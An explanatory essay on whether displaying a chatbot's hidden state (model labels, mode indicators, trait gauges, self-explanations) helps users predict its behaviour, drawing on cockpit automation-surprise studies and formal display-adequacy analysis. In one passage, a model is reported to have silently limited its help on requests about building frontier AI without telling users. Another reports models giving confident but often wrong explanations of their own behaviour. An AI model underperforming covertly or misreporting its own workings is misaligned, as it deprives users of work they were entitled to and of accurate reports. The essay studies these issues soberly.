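# Whether displaying a dialogue system's internal state helps users predict its behaviour

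## What is being displayed, and what counts as predicting the system?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a user in speech or text. Today it is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text, behind a chat interface. Much of what shapes its next reply never appears in the conversation. A state display is any part of the interface that shows the user some of this hidden state, such as the name of the model, a label for web search, a gauge, or a running text of the model's reasoning. Such displays are partly meant to help people predict what the system will do next. Researchers have studied whether displaying a machine's state has this effect for decades in aircraft and other automated machinery, but only in the last few years in chatbots.

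A biology student might ask Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, how a respiratory virus attaches to a cell and get a good answer. She then wants to ask which mutations would make it attach more tightly, but she doesn't know what will happen if she does. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists virology among the subjects where automated checks stop a large fraction of "dual-use" questions, whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. If the checks stop her question, Opus 5, a less capable model, answers instead, with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If Opus 5's own safety systems also block the question, she gets no answer and has to reword it.

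The system might also give a softened reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can answer some dual-use requests safely at a high level, where a binary choice between full compliance and refusal works badly. Users can find it hard to tell that a reply has been softened. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 at first did not notify users when it limited its effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, and Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible only after an outcry.

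The label arrives with the reply, too late to help a user who is hesitating over whether to send a question. It helps more with her next question, because the conversation then stays on Opus unless she switches back. If she does switch back, her old question is still in the conversation and may trigger the checks again, according to Anthropic's help page. The checks also read files, search results and stored memory, so something she never typed could trigger them. A gauge showing how close the conversation was to triggering a check, before she pressed send, would help her much more directly. Anthropic has a reason not to offer one, because people can probe visible safeguards, as the company notes in the statement that Willison quotes. Even a perfect gauge would help only if she looked at it and couldn't have guessed as much from the wording of her own question.

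### Internal state and modes

Internal state is anything inside the system that shapes its next reply but isn't part of the visible conversation. For the student, it includes the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts, usually hidden from the user), anything the product has stored from earlier chats, and the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing text). Some of it lies outside the network. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the checks that might stop her question are separate, smaller AI systems. Even with a perfect readout of Fable's own activations, she could still be surprised when one of those systems blocks her question.

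A mode is a condition of the system in which the same input gets a different response than it would in another condition. Caps lock, for example, determines whether the same key produces "a" or "A". In *The Humane Interface*, a book on interface design, Raskin (2000) tied modes to the user's attention. According to his definition, as given on DePaul University's course page *Modes*, an interface is modal with respect to a given gesture when the current state is not the user's locus of attention and the interface will execute one among several possible responses depending on that state. So the interface is not modal for a typist who has just pressed caps lock and is thinking about it, but it is modal ten minutes later, when the typist is thinking about the sentence instead.

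A label on the screen makes an interface less modal only if the user is attending to the state when they act. Mode awareness is the user's knowledge of the current mode and of what the system will do in it. Users can lack it even when the label is in plain view, as pilots have in cockpits that displayed the active mode.

Unlike caps lock, a chatbot can respond differently to the same input in the same mode, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. It may answer a question on one try and refuse it on the next. Knowing the mode therefore narrows down the possible responses, but may still leave several.

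### Four kinds of display

Identity displays, such as Anthropic's label, name the model or version that is answering. OpenAI has used a weaker form. In September 2025 it was testing a system that switched ChatGPT to a different model for individual sensitive messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This helps users who already suspect a switch.

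Mode displays show a condition that the user or the company has set, such as web search, a persona or a safety setting. In Fable, for example, when the checks flag a message, another model answers if the model-switching setting is on; otherwise the conversation pauses. A user who knows the setting can predict what would follow a flag, but not whether a message will be flagged. Mode labels, like model names, are normally accurate because the software that does the switching can also print the label. But a label such as "Opus 5" doesn't help users predict behaviour if they don't know how Opus 5 behaves.

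Internal readings are measurements taken inside the system, such as a confidence figure, or a trait score that estimates from the activations how far the model leans towards empathy or flattery. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) showed trait scores to people designing their own chatbot as a sunburst, a ring of wedges that grow longer as the score rises. Such measurements can be inaccurate. When the researchers checked their scores against system prompts written to express each trait at a set strength, the scores matched closely for empathy and toxicity but weakly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

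Verbal accounts are the model's written descriptions of its own workings. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) separates chain-of-thought explanations, where the model writes out its reasoning step by step, from post-hoc ones, where it justifies an answer it has already given. Users can't always get both. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company blocks requests to repeat the model's reasoning verbatim but allows questions like "why did you do that?" Verbal accounts are the easiest displays to read, but they have the weakest guarantee of accuracy because they are produced by the same network they describe.

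### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

To predict a system is to say in advance what it will do, and to explain it is to say why it does it. Some researchers judge explanations entirely by the predictions they allow. *Self-CTRL* (2026) takes this view and gives the example of a model that reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the report is accurate, a user can predict every refusal. The model will refuse a request for a bath bomb recipe but will not refuse a question about explosives that avoids the word. The user still doesn't know the cause, which could be a keyword filter, a quirk of training or a line in the system prompt. The cause would matter to an engineer trying to fix the behaviour, but the user doesn't need to know it to predict whether the model will refuse the next message.

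*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes the opposite case, in which an explanation looks reasonable but doesn't help people predict the system. Participants had to predict whether a program would classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The program had classified a sentence beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and one explanation method gave the word "bittersweet" as the only condition for that result. Participants then had to predict the result for an altered sentence, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other changes were made. The explanation covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for predicting the new result, which was negative. Across the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct, and no method improved on participants' accuracy before they saw any explanation.

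A system's explanation of itself can also make a reader's predictions worse. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other language models, which stood in for readers trying to predict that behaviour. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they improved the predictions of the weak stand-ins while worsening those of the strong ones. Human readers may react differently, but someone who already predicts fairly well from the conversation has more to lose by believing a bad explanation.

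### Testing predictions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed the two tests that most of this research now uses. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. The student does this when she guesses what will happen to her next question. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the system's output, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the student might see that Fable passed a question about a toxin to Opus 5, then predict whether it would still have done so if the question hadn't named the toxin.

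Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test was harder, because it asked people what they would have to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal turned it into a prediction task because that was easier to run at scale, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses their version. Forward simulation is closer to the purpose of most state displays, since the user can consult the display before the system replies, while the counterfactual test suits explanations, which accompany an answer.

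Neither test shows much without a comparison in which people go without the display. Hase and Bansal found that before participants saw any explanations, they correctly predicted the review program's output about 63% of the time. For a second program, which guessed whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, they were correct about 71% of the time. The most successful explanation method then added 11 percentage points on the income task. A final score alone would not have separated that gain from what people could do unaided. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also reports overall accuracy separately from the improvement once people have the explanation.

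In a before-and-after comparison, people may improve simply through practice, so a separate control group is useful. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, put all 246 participants through one session without trait scores. In the second session, 81 of them again saw only a list of trait definitions, while the rest saw the scores, so practice could not account for a difference between the groups. In *Neural Transparency*, by the same researchers, participants predicted their chatbot's traits before the sunburst appeared, so those predictions cannot show whether the sunburst improved their accuracy.

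### Scoring them

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so a user who predicts 14 of 20 replies correctly scores 70%. This measure can be misleadingly high when one outcome is rare. If a chatbot answers 95 of 100 requests, a user who always predicts an answer scores 95% without foreseeing any refusals. Accuracy also depends on which cases are counted. Hase and Bansal made people predict on every item. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured "simulation precision", which counts only the changed inputs for which the explanation implies an output. If an explanation covers 4 of 20 cases and gets all 4 right, its precision is 100%, but a person who had to flip a coin for the other 16 would average 60% accuracy across all 20.

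Calibration error is the gap between what a person predicts or rates and a reference value, and lower is better. In their 2026 study Karny and colleagues collected ratings on six traits, rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, and computed

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - s_t)^2}$$

where r is the person's rating of a trait and s is the reference value. Someone who misses three traits by 0.6 and gets the other three exactly right has an error of 0.42. More hangs on the reference value than on the formula. In this study it was the model's own trait score, the quantity that the display shows. A low error therefore means agreement with the gauge, and it says something about the model's behaviour only as far as the gauge does. (Forecasters use the word "calibration" differently: for them a person is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

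The Brier score is for predictions stated as probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and again lower is better. A user who gives an 80% chance of refusal scores 0.04 if the system refuses and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score suits a system whose replies vary from one try to the next. Suppose the system refuses a request 70% of the time. A user who forecasts 70% gets the best possible average over many tries, 0.21, while a user who forecasts 100% averages 0.30. Both users have the same accuracy, 70%, because both expect a refusal every time.

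### Why feeling informed is a different outcome

Asking people whether a display helped is much easier than testing their predictions, but their answers don't match the test results. Hase and Bansal had participants rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the program "thought what it did". On the income task, a composite of several explanation methods averaged 5.10, among the best ratings, but changed the accuracy of participants' predictions by only a third of a percentage point. The researchers detected no link between higher ratings and more correct predictions, though with only 39 user tests they could not rule out a modest one.

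Participants also found the sunburst in *Neural Transparency* helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7. Those who saw it trusted their chatbot somewhat more at the end than the control group did (5.60 against 5.13), but they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour. The trust result is shaky, because Karny and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how much trust changed over the session. Confidence can also rise without any readings. In the 2026 experiment, the control group's rating of its own predictive ability rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but Karny and colleagues found no improvement in its calibration.

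Trust is willingness to rely on a system, and users who can predict a system better may rightly trust it less. If a user learns that a chatbot will praise any business plan she shows it, she can predict its response very well, but she also has good reason to take the plan to someone else.

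## Why were pilots surprised by automation whose mode was on display?

Airline pilots had mode labels decades before chatbot users did, and far more training in how to use them. Yet in a survey from the 1980s, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. Sarter and Woods (1993) set out to explain this result in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Human-factors researchers call it an automation surprise when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

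### How an airliner flies itself

A flight management system is a set of computers that can steer an airliner from takeoff to landing. On the Boeing 737-300, which Sarter and Woods studied, pilots instruct it in two ways. They can type in a whole flight path, with speeds and altitudes along the route, for the system to follow. When an air traffic controller wants an immediate change, the pilots can instead turn a knob to set a single target, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet, and press a button to select the mode the system will use to reach it.

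A vertical mode determines what the aircraft holds steady as it climbs or descends, and what it lets vary. In vertical speed mode, it holds a chosen rate of climb, such as 2,000 feet a minute, even if the airspeed falls. In level change mode, it holds the airspeed and climbs at whatever rate the engines allow. In vertical navigation mode, it follows a profile the computer has calculated from the typed flight path. The autothrottle, which moves the engine levers, has its own modes. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes Boeing researchers as saying that a typical airliner had about 25 modes in all by 2004.

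The flight mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations on the main flight display, shows pilots which modes are active. On the generic modern version that Rosenkrans reproduces, the engaged modes appear in green. The armed modes, which take over when some condition is met, appear underneath in white. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a label that has just changed.

Modes also change without a pilot's command. Some of these changes are routine, such as the switch from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. Others protect the aircraft. If a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for a climb so steep that the airspeed drifts out of its target range, the system switches to level change mode. The rate of climb may then change dramatically, and the system announces the switch only with a new abbreviation on the annunciator.

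The abbreviation names the mode, but the pilot has to look elsewhere for the mode's current targets. Some are in the panel's windows, and others are several pages deep in the computer's menus. Engineers can formally test whether a display holds enough information to determine what happens next, but Sarter and Woods studied whether pilots could work it out in practice.

### What pilots failed to foresee

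Sarter and Woods count anticipation as part of mode awareness, so a pilot can read the current label correctly and still lack mode awareness if they don't know what the aircraft will do at the next waypoint.

The researchers first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, asking them to describe in detail occasions when the system had surprised them. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so the answers are better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur. Thirty-eight reports concerned the logic of vertical navigation. In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the path that the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that pilots had not commanded.

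In one of the vertical navigation cases, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. Later the aircraft reached the point where the display showed that the descent should begin. Vertical navigation, the autopilot and the autothrottle were all engaged, but the aircraft stayed level and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots had found the cause and started the descent, the aircraft was so far above its path that the system put it into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The crew knew they were in the right mode, but not that it depended on the cruising altitude they had entered before the controller changed the plan.

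For a more controlled test, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers built the flight around the problems that pilots had described in the survey. During quiet stretches, they asked the pilots what the system would do next, so parts of the experiment were a forward simulation test.

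Few of the pilots had trouble with routine jobs such as changing the route, but more had trouble with unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how he would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle is still driving the engines to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Of the four who did, one thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if he skipped it.

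The researchers also asked which labels would appear on the annunciator during the takeoff run. The two most important are "N1", shown while the autothrottle is driving the engines, and "THR HOLD", shown once the pilot can move the throttles by hand. Five pilots named both, 12 named one, and three named neither. This result would be weak evidence by itself, because a pilot who forgets a label's name may still know what the throttles will do. The answers about the abandoned takeoff are stronger evidence, because most pilots were wrong about what the throttles would do.

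Late in the flight, with the aircraft locked onto the radio beams that guide it to the runway, the pilots had to say how they would get out of approach mode if a controller told them to turn away. Three knew all three methods and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. In a real cockpit, a pilot might have to discover this mistake while trying to avoid another aircraft.

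Some of the experienced pilots hadn't suspected these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. In ordinary flying they could stick to a few familiar modes, so they rarely met situations that would have exposed the gaps. Sarter and Woods concluded that surveys of pilots probably understate the problem. Similarly, Hase and Bansal found that ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how well people could predict a program.

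These findings all came from one type of aircraft and a small group of volunteers, and some came from questions about hypothetical events. But a later full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, a more heavily automated aircraft, also produced mode errors and automation surprises. On the A320, pilots seemed more often to intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something they didn't want.

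### The crash at Bangalore

In 1990 an Airbus A320 hit the ground short of the runway at Bangalore, India. Sarter and Woods reconstruct what happened to the aircraft's modes, citing a trade-press report on data from the investigation.

The aircraft had come within 200 feet of the target altitude the crew had entered, so the system had gone into altitude acquisition, the phase in which the aircraft levels off. A pilot then selected a lower altitude. Normally he would also have had to pull the altitude knob to start an open descent, but during altitude acquisition selecting a lower altitude is enough, so the aircraft went into open descent mode.

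In open descent the engines go to idle, and the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose. This mode also ignores any altitude limits in the programmed flight path. With no engine power, the automation could hold the selected speed only by descending very steeply. The crew realised what had happened about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know he was within 200 feet of the old target. He therefore had no reason to expect a mode change and no particular reason to check the annunciator, which would have shown one. Their account doesn't record where he was looking, so this is a reconstruction, but it fits well with how the controls worked. The altitude selector was modal in Raskin's sense, because the pilot was probably not thinking about the state that determined its effect.

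Altitude acquisition continued to surprise pilots. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written accounts of surprising events and asked what caused them. In one account, an aircraft is climbing and the annunciator has begun to flash the abbreviation for altitude acquisition when a controller assigns a new altitude, below the aircraft's current one. The pilot sets the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing and never levels off. Of the 89 pilots who received this case, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave no acceptable ones. The pilots were not flying while they answered, and the written account included what the annunciator was showing.

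### Unseen labels, unknown consequences and uncommanded changes

A pilot may be surprised because they did not see the mode label, because they saw it but did not know what the mode would do, or because the mode changed by itself. These problems need different remedies, and a single accident can involve all three.

Pilots do miss mode labels. *Awareness and Actions a' La Mode* (2018), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, collects confidential reports from crews. In one, the crew of a small Embraer jet had set the aircraft to descend to 3,000 feet. At some point its vertical mode changed to one that held the nose at a fixed angle. The annunciator showed the new mode, but neither pilot noticed. The aircraft began to climb, and the crew discovered the problem when the captain saw that they had lost about 20 knots of airspeed. By then they were about 900 feet above their assigned altitude.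 In another report, the crew of a Boeing 737-800 was looking out of the window for a nearby aircraft on a clear day in New York when their own aircraft dropped out of its vertical mode and sank 500 feet too low.

These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often pilots miss a label. The Boeing researchers whom Rosenkrans quotes say pilots miss 30 to 40% of annunciator changes, despite the green box, but Rosenkrans doesn't describe how they got the figure. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that was better suited to explaining why labels go unnoticed. The researchers tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, during an hour's simulated flight. Three times they artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice, and after the flight they tested how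 well the pilot understood the automation.

The pilots watched basic readings such as airspeed and altitude much more than they watched the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had actually engaged, and they often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at a label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. Eye-tracking can't identify those cases by itself. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot may look at an indication without taking it in, and may also be aware of one he never looked at, for example because a colleague called out the new mode.

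Pilots can know which mode is active without knowing what it will do, as is clearest when they chose the mode themselves. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, approach mode would not start the descent unless the pilot had first set a lower altitude on the panel. Eight of the 20 pilots engaged the mode without setting one and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. A larger or brighter label would not have helped them, because they had just pressed the button for that mode.

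Mauro and colleagues found that pilots' ability to explain what the automation did depended heavily on how it works. In the easiest case, an aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway beam, a mistake that pilots can also make when flying by hand, and 83% of pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. Only 21% did so for a vertical navigation descent that missed its altitude restrictions, where the cause lay in calculations that the computer doesn't show. Pilots with more flying hours did no better. These figures may overstate how well pilots could predict such events, since explaining an event is easier in one way when the outcome is known.

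A crew can also misidentify a mode that it selected on purpose. On one aircraft that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots enter descent rate and descent angle in the same window, and the current display mode determines which one a number represents. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" look almost the same in the window, though they are hard to confuse when spoken aloud. Rosenkrans quotes the official report on a 1992 A320 crash in France, which found that the aircraft descended abnormally fast because its crew believed they had selected a different vertical mode.

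When the mode changes by itself, nothing prompts the pilot to look at the annunciator. Rosenkrans quotes a report from a captain who was turning a Boeing 737-700 onto an assigned heading when it hit another aircraft's wake turbulence. The jolt switched the autopilot out of the mode that was following the heading. Neither pilot noticed, and they were about 70 degrees off course when a controller corrected them. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers changed the vertical mode without any command from the pilots. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the annunciator showed every change as normal.

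The uncommanded mode change that levels an aircraft off at its target altitude rarely troubles pilots, because they expect the aircraft to level off there. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) argues that the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot has gaps in his understanding of it, and the display gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Uncommanded changes would have done much less harm to a pilot who understood the system well, because he would have known when to check the display.

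### Flying safely without watching the annunciator

Woods and Sarter found that breakdowns between crew and automation occur occasionally in everyday operations and usually have no significant consequences. They give much of the credit to crews and airlines, who develop workarounds, pass on warnings and restrict the use of troublesome modes. In another eye-tracking experiment, crews tracked the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the annunciator. If crews can fly safely this way, the annunciator may add little to what they already know from the flight plan, the altimeter and the airspeed.

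For most of a flight this is probably right. A crew that has programmed a descent for a certain point expects a descent there, and the label only confirms it. But the altimeter and airspeed indicator can reveal a wrong mode only after the aircraft has started to follow it. Woods and Sarter report that crews generally do find out this way, from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the mode display. That usually leaves enough time to recover. At Bangalore it didn't, and a pilot who had read and understood the words "open descent" would have had a warning before the aircraft was dangerously low.

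So the annunciator helps mainly by giving pilots more time on rare occasions, and an average over many flights would barely show that benefit. Incident reports can't measure it either, because a pilot who reads the label in time has no incident to report. But one of the NASA reports does describe a captain who found a fault by reading the label. On departure from Washington, he pressed the button for navigation mode, and the lights beside it came on. He then checked the main flight display, where the label showed that the aircraft was still in heading mode, which would take it straight past its turn. He pressed the button again without success, looked at the map, and shouted to the first officer to turn left. Controllers still raised a possible entry into prohibited airspace.

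The rarity of such moments also helps explain why pilots don't look more often. If nearly every glance at the annunciator confirms what a pilot already expects, it is usually more useful to look at the airspeed. The US airlines' trade association told pilots to scan the labels more, which goes against this reason to look elsewhere. Regulators have tried to make the display more noticeable. In guidance that followed rules effective in 2006, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends boxing or flashing a label for about ten seconds when an armed mode engages, and says that a sound may be warranted when the autopilot is nearing the limits of what it can control.

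A flashing box or a sound helps a pilot who would otherwise miss a mode change, but not one who sees the new label and doesn't know what the mode will do. To help the second pilot, Boeing worked on fuller training material and a simpler design whose labels, such as "CLIMB", name the aircraft's behaviour.

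## When does a display hold enough information to settle what comes next?

If a display shows the same label for two aircraft conditions that behave differently, neither better training nor a more noticeable label helps users predict what comes next. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, partly trace the idea that displays with too little information can cause surprises to Degani, Shafto and Kirlik (1999), in *Modes in Human-Machine Systems*. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, give a procedure engineers can use to check for this fault on paper, without recruiting users.

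### States, events and labels

Heymann and Degani describe a machine as a list of states and the events that move it between them. Some events are the user's actions, and others happen automatically. To do the task, the user has to tell certain groups of states apart. The display labels each state, and several states may share a label. The user also has a model of the machine, learnt from a manual or from training. Heymann and Degani's procedure checks whether the display and the user's model are good enough for a given machine and task.

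Their main example is a gearbox with three speeds (low, medium and high), which the driver changes by pushing a lever. Within each speed, the gearbox shifts automatically between torque modes. Low has three modes, medium has two and high has three, for a total of eight states. The driver needs to know only which speed the vehicle is in and which it is about to enter.

Suppose the dashboard shows only the speed. This is enough to predict what the lever will do when the vehicle is in medium or high, but not when it is in low. In low, pushing the lever up shifts the gearbox to medium from the first or second torque mode, but straight to high from the third. The dashboard shows "Low" in all three modes, so the gearbox looks random to the driver even though it follows fixed rules.

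### The adequacy condition

Two states can safely share a label only if the user doesn't need to tell them apart now, and won't need to tell apart the states they lead to. In symbols, let λ(p) be the label shown in state p, let c(p) be the group that the task puts p in, and let p·s be the state the machine reaches from p after a sequence of events s. The display is adequate if, for every pair of states p and q,

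$$\lambda(p)=\lambda(q)\;\Rightarrow\; c(p)=c(q)\ \text{ and }\ c(p\cdot s)=c(q\cdot s)$$

for every sequence s that can occur from both.

The gearbox shows why the condition covers sequences of events as well as single events. A push of the lever takes the vehicle to medium from either of the first two torque modes, but one label is not enough for both. After one automatic upshift, the first mode becomes the second and the second becomes the third, so the same push leads to medium in one case and to high in the other. Heymann and Degani tried a design with two labels for low, in which "Low-1" changed to "Low-2" at the first automatic upshift, and "Low-2" meant that the lever would lead to high. It failed because after a single upshift the gearbox was only in its second mode, where the lever still led to medium.

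To find a display that works, an engineer lists every pair of states, 28 of them for the gearbox, and crosses out the pairs that belong to different groups. The engineer then crosses out any pair that some event turns into a crossed-out pair, and repeats this until there are no more pairs to cross out. States can share a label if no pair of them has been crossed out. For the gearbox, the two medium states can share a label and so can the three high ones, but each low state needs its own, so the driver needs five labels instead of eight.

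This condition is demanding. If the dashboard measured the torque mode again after every shift, a driver who only wanted to know what the next push would do would need just two labels, one for the first two low modes and another for the third. The full condition matters to a driver who looks at the dashboard once and then keeps track by feeling each shift.

An adequate display can also be hard to read. In a more abstract example, Heymann and Degani reduced a machine with nine states to five groups, with one state belonging to two groups. They acknowledge that such displays are not necessarily intuitive.

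### How the user's picture goes wrong

Heymann and Degani compare the machine with the user's model by running the two side by side on paper. They look for error states, in which the user's model places the machine in the wrong group, and blocking states, in which the machine can do something visible that the user's model does not include. A chat product would have an error state if it switched models while the user's picture of it, based on the label, stayed the same. It would have a blocking state if the conversation could pause for a safety check that the help pages never mentioned.

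The side-by-side comparison can also reveal an event with two possible outcomes where the user cannot tell which will follow. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, found this in the autopilot of a modern airliner. If the pilot sets a new target altitude while the aircraft is levelling off in capture mode, the outcome depends on the altitude at which capture began.

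Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet, capture begins at 26,400, and the pilot lowers the target when the aircraft is at 26,700. If he sets 26,500, the autopilot will take the aircraft to the new target, but if he sets 26,300, it will ignore the target and keep climbing. He can't work out which will happen because no display records that capture began at 26,400 feet. The autopilot enters vertical speed mode either way, and that mode's label doesn't show whether the aircraft will ever level off.

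The manufacturer's training manual was also wrong, implying that any target below the current altitude would cancel the levelling-off during a climb. A pilot who believed the manual would see no reason to look at the altitude at which capture began, so displaying it would not help.

Degani and colleagues also quote an incident report from a crew climbing to 27,000 feet. The autopilot was already in capture mode when a controller told them to descend to 24,000 feet. The first officer set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. The crew could in principle have foreseen the climb from the manual's rule, which was correct in this case because 24,000 feet was well below the aircraft. The incident is therefore better evidence that pilots overlook this change than that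 missing information makes it unpredictable.

Many other surprises would still occur with an adequate display. Trippe and Mauro analysed 234 reports from 2012 in which airline crews described unexpected actions by the automation. They identified a trigger in 213, and 66% of these involved human errors in operating the automation, often while the pilots tried to follow a controller's instructions. Pilots choose whether to file such reports, so the percentage may not hold for surprises in general.

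### What memory adds

A display that fails the condition may still be enough for a user who remembers earlier events. For example, a pilot who looked at the altimeter when capture began could supply the missing figure of 26,400 feet from memory, if he knew it mattered.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was still on. At his exit he lifted his foot to slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control started driving the car again, and he lost control as it sped into an empty intersection.

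The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was waiting to resume at 40. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from them whether it would resume that speed. Andre and Degani conclude that to anticipate a machine, a user needs an accurate model of it, some way of sensing the events that change its state, and a record of the states it has been in. They argue that the display should supply that record, so that the user doesn't have to remember anything.

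A chat window already shows part of the record, because the user can scroll up and reread the conversation. It doesn't show events outside the conversation, such as a check on an attached file.

### A chat product with one label too few

Imagine a chat product with a large model and a small one. Every conversation starts with the large model. If a message or file touches on a sensitive topic, the software sets a hidden flag, and the next medical question then goes to the small model, which handles the rest of the conversation. The label shows only which model is active. A user who wants to know which model will answer her question about mixing two medicines can be in any of three states:

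| Hidden state | Original label | Model that answers the medical question | Repaired label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no flag | Large model | Large | Large model |
| Large model, flag set | Large model | Small | Large model, sensitive topic flagged |
| Small model | Small model | Small | Small model |

The first two states share a label because the large model is active in both. But the same medical question keeps the conversation with the large model in one state and moves it to the small model in the other. The original display therefore fails the condition, and adding the words "sensitive topic flagged" fixes this.

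A display can meet the condition even if its wording is unhelpful. The labels "Large model A" and "Large model B" would meet it, although they would mean nothing to someone who hadn't read the manual. The label "Large model, medical questions go to small model" would meet it equally well and help more people, because it describes what will happen.

Whether a display is adequate depends on what the user is trying to predict, so the product doesn't have to show everything that is hidden. Suppose it also stores a preference for short answers, which has no effect on the choice of model. A user needs to see that preference to predict the length of the reply, but not to predict which model will answer.

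### When the system behaves by chance

Degani and colleagues assume that a machine in a given state always responds to an event in the same way. This assumption fails for language models, so the natural extension is to require that states with the same label give the same probability of each outcome the user cares about. Even if a display meets this requirement, the user may still be unsure what any given reply will be.

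Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of messages overall and has a light marked "cautious", which is on for a quarter of turns. It refuses half of the messages sent while the light is on, and 10% of the rest. Over 200 typical turns the results would be:

| | Turns | Refusals | Best forecast of refusal | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Light off | 150 | 15 | 10% | 0.09 |
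| Light ignored | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.16 |

Someone who ignores the light does best by always guessing that the chatbot will answer, which is right 80% of the time. Watching the light can't improve on that. When the light is off, "answer" is still the best guess, and when it is on, either guess is right half the time. That makes 25 correct guesses in the 50 turns with the light on and 135 in the 150 turns with it off, or 80% overall.

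But the user who watches the light makes better forecasts. Her average Brier score is a quarter of 0.25 plus three quarters of 0.09, or 0.13, compared with 0.16 for the user who ignores it. The improvement equals the average squared distance between the refusal rate under each setting of the light and the overall rate:

$$0.25\,(0.5-0.2)^2+0.75\,(0.1-0.2)^2=0.03$$

The light can still be useful to her even though it never makes her best guess more accurate. Suppose each refusal takes up three minutes of her time, and she can always prevent one by spending a minute rewording her message first. If she knows only the overall refusal rate, rewording isn't worth the time, and she loses 120 minutes to refusals over the 200 turns. If she rewords only when the light is on, she spends 50 minutes rewording and loses 45 to the remaining refusals, so she saves 25 minutes. A study that scored only whether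 her guesses were right would show no benefit from the light.

### Information beyond the visible conversation

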